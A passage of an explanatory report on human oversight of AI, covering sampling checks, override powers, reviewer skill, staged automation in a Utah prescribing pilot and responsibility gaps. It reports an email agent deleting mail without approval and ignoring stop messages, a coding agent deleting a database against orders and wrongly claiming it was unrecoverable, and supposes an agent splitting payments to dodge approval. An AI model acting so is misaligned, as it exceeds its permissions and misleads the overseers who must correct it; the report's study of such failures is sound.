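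The study had only 12 participants, too few to rule out that the design helps or harms accuracy. Participants could use the web, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life, so the detection rate, about half in the study, may be lower in practice.

The most useful part of the specification may have been the list of assumptions. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, and living there affects the price. Nothing in the agent's steps would look wrong to a reader, but the user knows where the family lives. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 214 people used AI plans for writing tasks. Asking about the assumptions behind a plan did the most to stop people from accepting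 poor work, and it didn't make the task feel harder. However, people found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed.

### Checking a sample

An organisation whose AI produces thousands of results a week can't inspect them all, but it can inspect a random sample. Suppose 1% of the results are wrong and the reviewer recognises every error. The probability that *n* checks turn up at least one error is

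1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 95% for 300 checks. If the reviewer recognises only half the errors, each check has a 0.5% chance of finding one, and it takes about 600 checks to reach the same 95%. The participants in the third agent study caught about half the errors and needed nearly four minutes per result. At that pace, 600 checks would take about 38 hours.

The same arithmetic applies when reviewers find no errors in a sample. If a perfect reviewer checks 300 results and finds no errors, the organisation can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all results are wrong. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, that limit rises to 2%. An organisation that has never tested its reviewers with planted errors doesn't know which limit applies.

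Checking a sample measures the error rate but removes hardly any errors. If 100 of 10,000 results are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and the other 97 or so will go out unless somebody acts on the findings.

Random sampling is worst at catching rare failures that do great harm. An AI might handle 100,000 payments a year, getting 1,000 of them slightly wrong at a cost of €20 each and sending ten to a fraudster at a cost of €1 million each. The small errors would cost €20,000 in total and the large ones €10 million. A random sample of 300 payments would almost certainly include some of the small errors, but would have only a 3% chance of including a large one. A manager who looked only at the sample would probably conclude that the AI makes a few small mistakes. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the large errors, the company would have to check about 26,000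 payments.

The company should therefore base many of its checks on how much an error would cost. It could inspect every payment above €100,000 and every payment to a new account, and sample the rest at random. It still needs the random sample because it may be wrong about where the expensive errors are. It also has to start a new sample whenever the AI changes, since clean results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

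### When nobody learns the right answer

All of this assumes that the reviewer can find out whether a result was right, and sometimes the reviewer's own decision prevents that. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know* (2023), Francis de Véricourt and Hüseyin Gürkan modelled a doctor who supervises an AI that recommends whether to do a biopsy. The doctor wants to make the best choice for each patient and gradually learns how good the AI is, but only a biopsy can show whether the AI was right, so the doctor learns nothing about its accuracy from the cases where they decide against one.

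For example, suppose the AI recommends a biopsy for 100 patients. The doctor agrees in 60 cases, and 45 of those patients have cancer. The AI was right in 75% of the cases anyone checked. But nobody knows whether the other 40 patients have cancer, so the AI's accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 45%, if none of those 40 does, to 85%, if they all do and the doctor was wrong to overrule the AI each time.

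More experience doesn't necessarily solve this, because the doctor's opinion of the AI affects which cases they get to learn from. De Véricourt and Gürkan show that under some conditions the doctor never works out whether the AI is better and keeps overruling it from time to time. The doctor may also end up convinced that the AI is better when it isn't. In practice, some missed cancers are found later, so real doctors can learn a little more than the one in the model. A hospital could learn more, and sooner, by giving a follow-up scan to a random sample of the patients for whom the doctor decided against a biopsy.

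## Override: the power to stop, correct and take over

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and a bookkeeper notices that one invoice looks fake. If the agent has only proposed the payment, she can reject it. If the money has gone out, she has to try to get it back. If the agent is paying one fake invoice after another, she needs to stop it, and then somebody has to pay the real suppliers by hand. *Override* means rejecting, correcting, reversing or stopping what a system does, and it often leads to taking over the work. Each of these powers has different requirements.

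| Power | Time | Access | Reversibility | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation | Enough to check the invoice before the payment goes out | A refusal that the agent can't get around | Not needed, since nothing has happened yet | Telling a fake invoice from a real one |
| Undo an action | Before the recipient moves the money | A record of the payment and a bank that will recall it | Essential | Knowing what else the payment affected |
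| Stop the system | Seconds or minutes | A switch that works even if the agent ignores messages | The work must be safe to leave half finished | Recognising trouble, but little bookkeeping |
| Do the task oneself | Hours or days, starting at once | Accounts, files and passwords | Early mistakes must be fixable | Full unaided skill |

A company that promises "a person can always override the AI" may mean only one of three things, that the person can stop it, correct it or take over its work. A bookkeeper who has spent five years approving the AI's payments can still press a stop button but may no longer know how to close the month's accounts. The EU's AI Act covers rejecting or reversing an AI's output and stopping the system, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to do the work instead.

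### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Users of AI agents can often stop them and undo some of what they did, but not always. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported that she had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete, and to wait for her approval. It started deleting emails without waiting. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and ended the program. An agent may ignore or lose track of a message telling it to stop, but ending the program works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions.

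In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway, and it worked. Users therefore need a way to find out what they can undo without asking the agent. (These are two people's accounts, so they don't show how common such failures are.)

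Some tools now save earlier versions automatically. *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced checkpoints that let users of the coding agent return to an earlier state. At launch, the checkpoints covered the agent's own file edits but not the effects of commands it had run, so a user could undo a bad rewrite but not an email the agent had sent by running a command.

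A delay can make an action reversible. Email programs with an "undo send" button hold each message for a few seconds before sending it. The bookkeeper's company could hold every payment above €10,000 for an hour, though this helps only if somebody looks at the queue. Stopping an agent also takes planning. If someone halts it while it is moving customer records, some records may end up in both systems and others in neither, so its developers have to decide beforehand where it can safely stop.

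An agent can also get around an override without ignoring it. If the bookkeeper rejects a payment of €15,000, the agent might split it into two payments that are each too small to need approval. Microsoft addressed this kind of behaviour in a draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026. The draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. It also requires them to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

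Users will probably notice the rule about failing most often, since they rarely need to shut a model down. When an agent openly gives up, the decision returns to a person, who can change the rule or do the task another way. But the agent will sometimes abandon a harmless job because somebody wrote a rule badly. That seems acceptable for an agent that handles money, but less clearly so for one that sorts holiday photos.

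Microsoft's draft code of conduct describes how the company wants its AI models to behave, but Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Even if the training succeeds, companies should be able to revoke an agent's passwords and network access from outside the agent, because they will most need to stop it when it isn't behaving as its developer intended.

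### When more overriding makes things worse

People who can override an AI will sometimes overrule it when it was right. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 60% of the errors, and spoils 2% of the right answers. Compared with the AI alone, the number of correct decisions changes by

0.60 × 50 − 0.02 × 950 = 30 − 19 = +11.

If the reviewer then loses skill and corrects only 30% of the errors, the change is

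0.30 × 50 − 0.02 × 950 = 15 − 19 = −4.

The company is now paying a reviewer who makes its results slightly worse. Two more cases show how much the reviewer's effect depends on their caution and on the AI.

| Case | AI errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled reviewer | 50 | 30 | 19 | +11 |
| Same reviewer after losing skill | 50 | 15 | 19 | −4 |
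| Skilled reviewer who overrides only on strong evidence (corrects 40%, spoils 0.5%) | 50 | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| Skilled reviewer with a better AI | 10 | 6 | 20 | −14 |

The cautious reviewer overrides about half as often as the first one and does more good. In the last row, the reviewer is just as skilled, but the AI makes so few errors that there are far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. To do more good than harm when the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. With ten errors, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely.

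These calculations assume that every mistake is equally serious, that each correction produces the right answer, and that losing skill doesn't affect how often the reviewer spoils a right answer. But a less skilled reviewer might spoil more right answers, or might lose confidence, override less and so spoil fewer. If the share of right answers spoiled fell to 1%, the reviewer who corrects 30% of the errors would still add about five correct decisions.

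How much harm each mistake does matters even more. If leaving an AI error in place does five times as much harm as spoiling a correct answer, the reviewer who has lost skill prevents 75 units of harm and causes 19. This could be true of a radiologist whose good overrides catch cancers and whose bad ones lead only to an unnecessary second scan.

When all mistakes are equally serious, overriding helps if more than half of the overrides are right. The skilled reviewer was right in 30 of 49 overrides, but in only 15 of 34 after losing skill. An employer can test this by following up a few dozen overrides, which is much easier than following up 1,000 decisions. However, checking only the overrides won't reveal the errors that the reviewer missed.

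### Child-welfare screeners and bail judges

Some of the best evidence that people can resist a faulty system comes from the American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had distorted the risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 calls about possible abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, where staff had to decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most cases a score from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn down those it marked as mandatory. Some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zeros, which made some scores too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the software should have shown.

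Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The family visits that followed supported these choices. When social workers visited, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably strong resistance to inflated scores, except among the highest ones. This may be because missing a child in danger seems worse than making an unnecessary visit, although such a visit can be very distressing for a family.

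The staff may never have realised that any score was wrong, but the records they could consult still held the facts that the software had replaced with zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit this access, the time to use it, and the staff's having learned the job before the software arrived. The researchers don't know whether people hired later would do as well. If newcomers learn to start from the score, the county could keep the same override rules and still lose most of the protection.

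Judges who overrule risk scores have a much worse record. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large American city. An algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or commit a new crime if released, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it. To separate skill from leniency, they compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

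The researchers couldn't observe whether jailed defendants would have missed a court date, just as a doctor never learns the result of a biopsy that nobody did. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers used defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar jailed defendants would have done if released. The results depend on this extrapolation, although several other ways of doing it gave similar answers.

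Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked the overrides at random.

Experience didn't explain the difference, since the better judges had served about as long as the others, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants, but seem to have made better use of information it didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

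Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because mistakes then had milder consequences for the judge.

These findings are compatible with those from the hotline. The screeners had the correct facts in front of them and protected families from scores that a fault had distorted. The judges were trying to improve on an algorithm that was working normally, in a task where prediction is hard for anyone. An organisation could reasonably let people override an algorithm in case it develops a fault, and still discourage them from doing so routinely.

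Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule for overrides suits everyone, and suggest training the weaker judges or limiting their discretion. A hospital or benefits office could limit discretion by asking staff to name a specific fact the system lacked before they overrule it. A screener could then still act on what she heard in a call. But limiting discretion also takes away practice in making decisions, and a court might have other reasons to leave a decision about someone's freedom to a judge.

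### Taking over at short notice

Taking over is hardest when the system hands back the task without warning. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board and the autopilot on. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became unreliable, and the autopilot switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from stalling, or losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

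The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding its nose angle and engine power roughly where they had been. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the handover, killing everyone on board.

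The pilots had full authority and working controls, but they had no clear idea of what was happening and very little time to form one. The stall warning made this harder because it went silent when the measured speed fell very low and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action seemed to bring the problem back. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the co-pilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there, so their lack of practice was partly never-skilling.

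Other crews had kept control after similar failures, so pilots can sometimes manage a sudden handover. But this crew had to recognise a failed instrument and work out what the aircraft was doing, the tasks that the 747 pilots found hardest in the simulator.

Many AI systems can be paused while people decide what to do, unlike an aircraft in flight. A company can suspend payments until the morning, and a software team can go back to last week's version while it looks for a fault. Where pausing is safe, the person taking over needs skill but not fast reactions, and may have time to relearn something. Where it isn't, the organisation needs people who have recently practised that emergency, or has to keep them involved enough that they already know what is happening when they take over.

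### Loosening control in stages

An organisation can also give an AI more freedom a step at a time, so that people find its weaknesses while they can still correct them easily. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams and gels to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. The second stage runs to 500 patients, and in it the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions every day. After that, a physician checks a sample of its decisions every week.

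The state's account, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, differs somewhat. In it, two physicians approve each early prescription, second-stage reviews are weekly, and the final checks are monthly and cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

Either way, the physicians can at first reject a prescription, but later they can only correct one after the patient may have used it. This is acceptable mainly because the likely harm is small. The AI can choose only from approved treatments for the skin and can't prescribe pills. It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. As a general rule, the office is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

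To move beyond the first stage, the AI has to agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must never miss a "hard stop", a patient it should have turned away or referred. The second requirement matters because choosing a slightly different cream lowers the agreement rate as much as writing a dangerous prescription.

A hundred patients is a small test, though. If physicians agree with 97 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 91% to 99%. The evidence on hard stops may be weaker still. If only ten of the first 100 patients should have been turned away, an AI that misses a quarter of such patients could catch all ten by luck. Fixed rules should make these misses rare when patients answer truthfully, but testers could check this safely with several hundred invented patients. The office says that independent auditors test these safeguards.

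Physicians can also agree with an AI's prescription that is wrong. A physician who sees the prescription first may go along with it, so agreement would be better evidence if physicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's. The same doubt applies to Nolla's own figure, reported by ASCO AI in Oncology, that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

Other pilots in Utah have different thresholds. Legion Health's AI renews existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. In a third pilot, Doctronic's AI could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed this to 250 within each group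 of medications. That was a sensible correction, because 250 good decisions about blood-pressure pills are little evidence that the AI can handle asthma inhalers.

Returning to full physician review should take much less evidence than reducing it. A needless return takes up some of physicians' time, while a delayed one could harm more patients. Under Utah's rules, Nolla must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. A slow decline, such as falling agreement in the regular samples, should also trigger full review, as should a new version of the AI.

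Nolla can't loosen the safety protocol on its own when the AI seems to be doing well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows only written changes signed by all parties. The pilot is therefore closer to a stable allocation than to an adaptive one, even though the AI's share of the work grows.

Returning to full review also requires enough physicians. If the AI were prescribing for 1,000 patients a week and the physicians had time to check only 100, the other 900 would have to wait, or the physicians might be tempted to approve prescriptions without reading them. Nolla could stop taking new patients for a few weeks, because acne can usually wait. A similar service for heart medication would need spare physicians from the first day.

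## Matching responsibility to control

Suppose the physicians in such a service do start approving prescriptions they have no time to read, and one prescription harms a patient. A physician signed it, but the company decided how many prescriptions each physician would get. If all the blame falls on the physician, they are held responsible for a situation they couldn't control. If the company points to the physician's signature and the physician blames the AI, nobody may be held responsible for the harm.

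### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names the first problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is the person nearest to an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology at the person's expense.

In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing in self-driving mode killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and it wasn't designed to warn the driver. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule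 out charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The safety driver did have some control. American accident investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone and would probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber settled with the victim's family. Only the driver faced criminal charges, although the company had far more power to change the job than she did.

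Official rules can make this outcome almost automatic. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for an aircraft and has final authority over it. Under the certification standard that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a crash follows a handover, as with Air France flight 447, the only failure under these rules is the pilot's. Before the crash, Airbus knew that the airspeed probes on that aircraft model could ice up and had begun to replace them, but flight 447 still had the old ones. American news reports mostly led with the pilots' mistakes.

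Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to six known massive overdoses. The manufacturer took the blame in lawsuits and newspapers. Elish points out that the public didn't hear about the accidents until nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technicians also had no way to see that anything was wrong. This suggests that operators are most at risk of blame in the first days after a public accident, when people know who was at the controls but little else. Elish draws on a handful of famous accidents and studies public blame more than court decisions, so the paper can't show how common the problem is.

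### Harm that nobody answers for

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the opposite problem. Traditionally, the operator of a machine is responsible for what it does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do, but no manual can do this for a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this. If responsibility requires control, and nobody had enough control over the lift, then nobody is responsible for the delay.

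Real examples are harder to find. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) mentions a ten-year-old girl who asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge. Alexa told her to touch a live plug with a penny, a challenge it had found on a web page. No one at Amazon had chosen it, and her parents could hardly have expected it. But Amazon had decided to let Alexa read out web pages that no one had checked, and it changed the software afterwards. Most supposed gaps look like this on closer inspection, because somebody decided to put the system into use and could have limited what it did.

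Several philosophers therefore reject Matthias's conclusion. Tigard (2020) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our ways of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Kiener thinks AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck still owes the parents an account of what happened. If the lorry drives itself, its engineers, testers and interface designers may all owe the parents an account.

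This is only a partial reply to Matthias, who also asked whom we may fairly blame or make pay. Having many people to ask may not help the parents much either, since each can point to the others.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator may feel guilty for years whatever they decide, and a machine could spare them the choice. However, somebody would still have to write the rule the machine follows, so the burden might just move from the doctor to a committee.

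Organisations can fill many gaps in responsibility. In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after their flight. The airline refused to pay, and argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal didn't need to find an employee who had made a mistake. But a large company may treat such payments as a cost of doing business, and a small company without insurance may be unable to pay for a serious injury.

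Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that much of this debate repeats older disputes about what responsibility is. In practice, it helps to ask separately who deserves blame, who owes an explanation, who pays, and who has to prevent a repeat. Perhaps nobody at Air Canada deserved much blame for the chatbot's answer, but the airline still had to pay, and only the airline could fix the problem.

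### What real control requires

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of *meaningful human control* in 2018. They developed it for autonomous weapons and also applied it to driverless cars. It has two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in a situation. One image classifier seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in most of the wolf photos, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that recognised enemy soldiers by a similarly incidental feature would not be under meaningful control, however well it did in tests.

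*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the developers of an AI that reads scans know it is unreliable for children, but assume the hospital is responsible for how it is used. The head of radiology accepts that responsibility but doesn't know about the problem with children. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, even though everyone acted in good faith.

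The theory doesn't require a person to approve each action. A city could keep a driverless bus under control by giving it a separate lane, away from cyclists. But the theory leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. A benefits agency may want to cut costs while claimants want a fair hearing, and a system that served only the agency could still be under meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they see control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

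Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who worked on highly automated cars, offered a simpler test in 2012. They distinguished a person's *ability* (the skill and resources to act, including time), *authority* (what the person may do), *control* (actually influencing events) and *responsibility*. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

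A passenger who is allowed to overrule an autopilot but can't fly has too much authority, and a reviewer who would lose their job over a faulty release but can't delay it has too much responsibility. Even someone with enough ability and authority has control only if they use them.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2021) applies this rule to AI and adds that people who exert more control should carry more responsibility. In one example, a manager has the final say on hiring but signs whatever the AI recommends. The manager has the authority to reject a candidate but little ability to use it well without taking part in the assessment. The paper also holds that an AI can have ability and authority but never responsibility, so people have to answer for whatever it does.

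Requiring that nobody has more responsibility than authority can't by itself prevent a responsibility gap, because the requirement is met even when nobody has any responsibility. An organisation therefore has to check the whole task as well as each person, and name somebody who answers for everything the AI may do. This should usually be whoever gave the AI permission and could withdraw it.

Tying responsibility to ability also seems to reward ignorance, since a manager could avoid blame by never learning how the system works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deal with this by looking at earlier choices. A drunk driver can't control the car but is responsible for choosing to drink, and a manager who refused to read the test reports is responsible for not knowing what they contained.

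### An engineer with 400 approvals

These theories suggest five questions about each task. Who decides? Who can see what is happening? Who can intervene? Who has the skill and time to do so? Who answers for the result? If the person who answers for the result isn't named under any of the other questions, they are a potential crumple zone. If no one answers for it, there is a responsibility gap.

Suppose a software company requires an engineer to approve 400 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day. She has

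8 × 60 × 60 / 400 = 72 seconds

for each change, without a single break. If a proper review takes ten minutes and she can concentrate on reviewing for six hours a day, she can do 36 of them, or 9%.

| Question | At present | A better match |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The engineer, on all 400 changes | The engineer on the 36 riskiest, her manager on how to release the rest |
| Who can see? | She sees the changed code but not the test results | She sees both, and the manager sees how many defects get through |
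| Who can intervene? | She can reject a change but can't slow the agent | She can also pause the agent |
| Who has the skill and time? | She has the skill, but only 72 seconds | She has about ten minutes per change |
| Who answers? | The engineer, for all 400 | The engineer for her 36 reviews, the manager for the rest |

The company can change how many changes she has to review, her authority or her liability. If it wants a person to review every change properly, it needs 12 engineers instead of one. If it only gives her the authority to hold back changes she hasn't reviewed, the backlog will grow by 364 changes a day, and she will soon come under pressure to release them unreviewed. If it only stops holding her liable for reviews she had no time to do, that would be fairer to her but wouldn't directly protect customers.

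She could catch more defects by reviewing fewer changes, as an invented example shows. Suppose four of the 400 daily changes contain a serious defect, and she catches one in ten of these defects when she spends 72 seconds on each change. In a month of 20 working days, she catches 8 of 80. Now suppose she instead spends ten minutes on each of the day's 36 riskiest changes, which contain half the defects, and catches three-quarters of those. She then catches 30 a month and misses 10. The 40 defects in the changes she doesn't review still get through, but they are now her manager's responsibility, which gives the manager a reason to pay for better automatic tests or have the agent make fewer changes.

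The engineer keeps some responsibility even under the present arrangement. If she knows that her approvals mean little and tells no one, other people will rely on them. Van den Hoven argues that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. That seems reasonable for an airline captain who can refuse to take off, but less so for a junior employee who can't refuse the work.

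Companies could work out in advance how much AI work one person can sensibly oversee. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and say it is crucial to find out how many agents one person can reliably oversee. Many AI products leave this problem to the user, which in Flemisch's terms assigns responsibility without ability. Mitchell and colleagues observe that guidelines and messages in AI apps tell people to double-check the output but give them almost no means of doing so.

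### When the car is legally the driver's problem, and when it isn't

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* shifts responsibility for driving away from the person in the vehicle when a self-driving feature takes over. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't doing so because an authorised self-driving feature is on. If the car runs a red light while the feature is on, this person generally commits no offence. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, every authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, called the "authorised self-driving entity". A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee it.

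Everyone has to know exactly when responsibility shifts. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must specify how the feature is switched on and off, and where and in what circumstances it may drive. The user-in-charge must stay fit to drive, and loses the protection if they fail to take over within the time allowed after a prompt from the car. If regulators accept too short a warning, they could recreate the crumple zone that the law is meant to remove.

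The company faces mainly regulatory penalties, such as fines or losing its authorisation, rather than simply inheriting the driver's criminal liability. Careless driving that could send a person to prison may therefore only cost a company money. Victims are better protected. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes that a 2018 law already made insurers responsible for compensating people injured in accidents involving automated vehicles. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or its owner caused the crash.

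This scheme was not yet fully in operation in late 2026. In September the government was still consulting on the safety principles that will guide authorisation, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare, gave 2027 as the target for full implementation. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that companies have been able to apply for permits to run driverless taxis since May, but that London's first robotaxi service didn't use this route. The British company Wayve runs the service through Uber, and the cars have ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. The person at the wheel therefore still has a driver's legal duties, much like the safety driver in Arizona.

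Most cars on sale have only driver assistance, which may steer and brake but requires the driver to keep watching. Criminal courts have held drivers responsible for crashes that happened while it was on. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people in it. The Tesla's driver pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023.

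Civil juries can also consider the manufacturer's part, and they have reached different verdicts. In October 2023 a California jury found no manufacturing defect in a Tesla that had left the road and killed its owner, whose family blamed Autopilot. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a crash in which a Tesla killed a young woman after its driver, who was using Autopilot, reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

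The Miami verdict comes closer than the criminal cases to matching responsibility to control. The driver could have watched the road, while Tesla decided where Autopilot would work, how closely it would monitor drivers and how to advertise it. But a jury divides responsibility only after somebody has been hurt, and the next jury may divide it differently. The British law is meant to settle more of that division in advance, and it also makes it an offence to market driver assistance misleadingly as self-driving.

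### Clinicians who use AI

Professional guidance for doctors leaves most of the responsibility with the individual doctor. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that doctors who use AI should be accountable for any resulting harm and ready to explain why they followed the AI's advice. Britain's General Medical Council likewise holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. This guidance doesn't stop an injured patient from suing the hospital or the developer, but the doctor is the easiest to identify.

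By Flemisch's test, the guidance is fair to a doctor who can examine the patient, understands the AI's limits and has time to disagree. It is much less fair to a radiologist whose hospital has doubled the number of scans per shift because the AI is supposed to speed up reading. The radiologist is still allowed to reject any of the AI's findings but no longer has time to judge them all. The hospital set that pace, so it should answer for the errors that result, just as the software manager should answer for the quota of 400 changes.

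A rule that relies on the doctor's judgment also fits poorly with the later stages of Utah's acne pilot, when the AI prescribes before any physician has looked at the case. Before the first patient is treated, a medical version of the British scheme would name the company responsible for those prescriptions and the insurer that pays if one causes harm.

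## Stable allocation or as much automation as possible

Once a company and an insurer take responsibility for an AI's prescriptions, people will ask why a physician should still review any of them. Under maximal automation, the clinic would keep the physician only as long as the AI did the job worse or at greater cost. Under stable allocation, the clinic would reserve some tasks for physicians in advance and accept that it might sometimes get less done.

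### The case for maximal automation

Keeping people on a task that an AI does better harms whoever depends on the result. When a doctor does some colonoscopies without software to stay in practice, a few patients leave with an adenoma that the software would have found. They didn't agree to take that risk so the doctor could practice. The doctor's time might also be better spent on a patient waiting for an appointment.

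Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make a broader argument in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). A vacuum cleaner makes a cleaner faster, but each room still needs a person in it, whereas robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms at once. The same limit applies when people check an AI's work. If a person has to spend ten minutes checking each task that used to take an hour, output per person can rise at most sixfold, however fast the AI becomes.

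Barnett and colleagues also think full automation is inevitable. They point out that inventors often reach the same idea independently, as when Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Countries can do without nuclear power because they have other sources of electricity, but many built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. They argue that AI has no substitute either, so a country that refused it would fall far behind.

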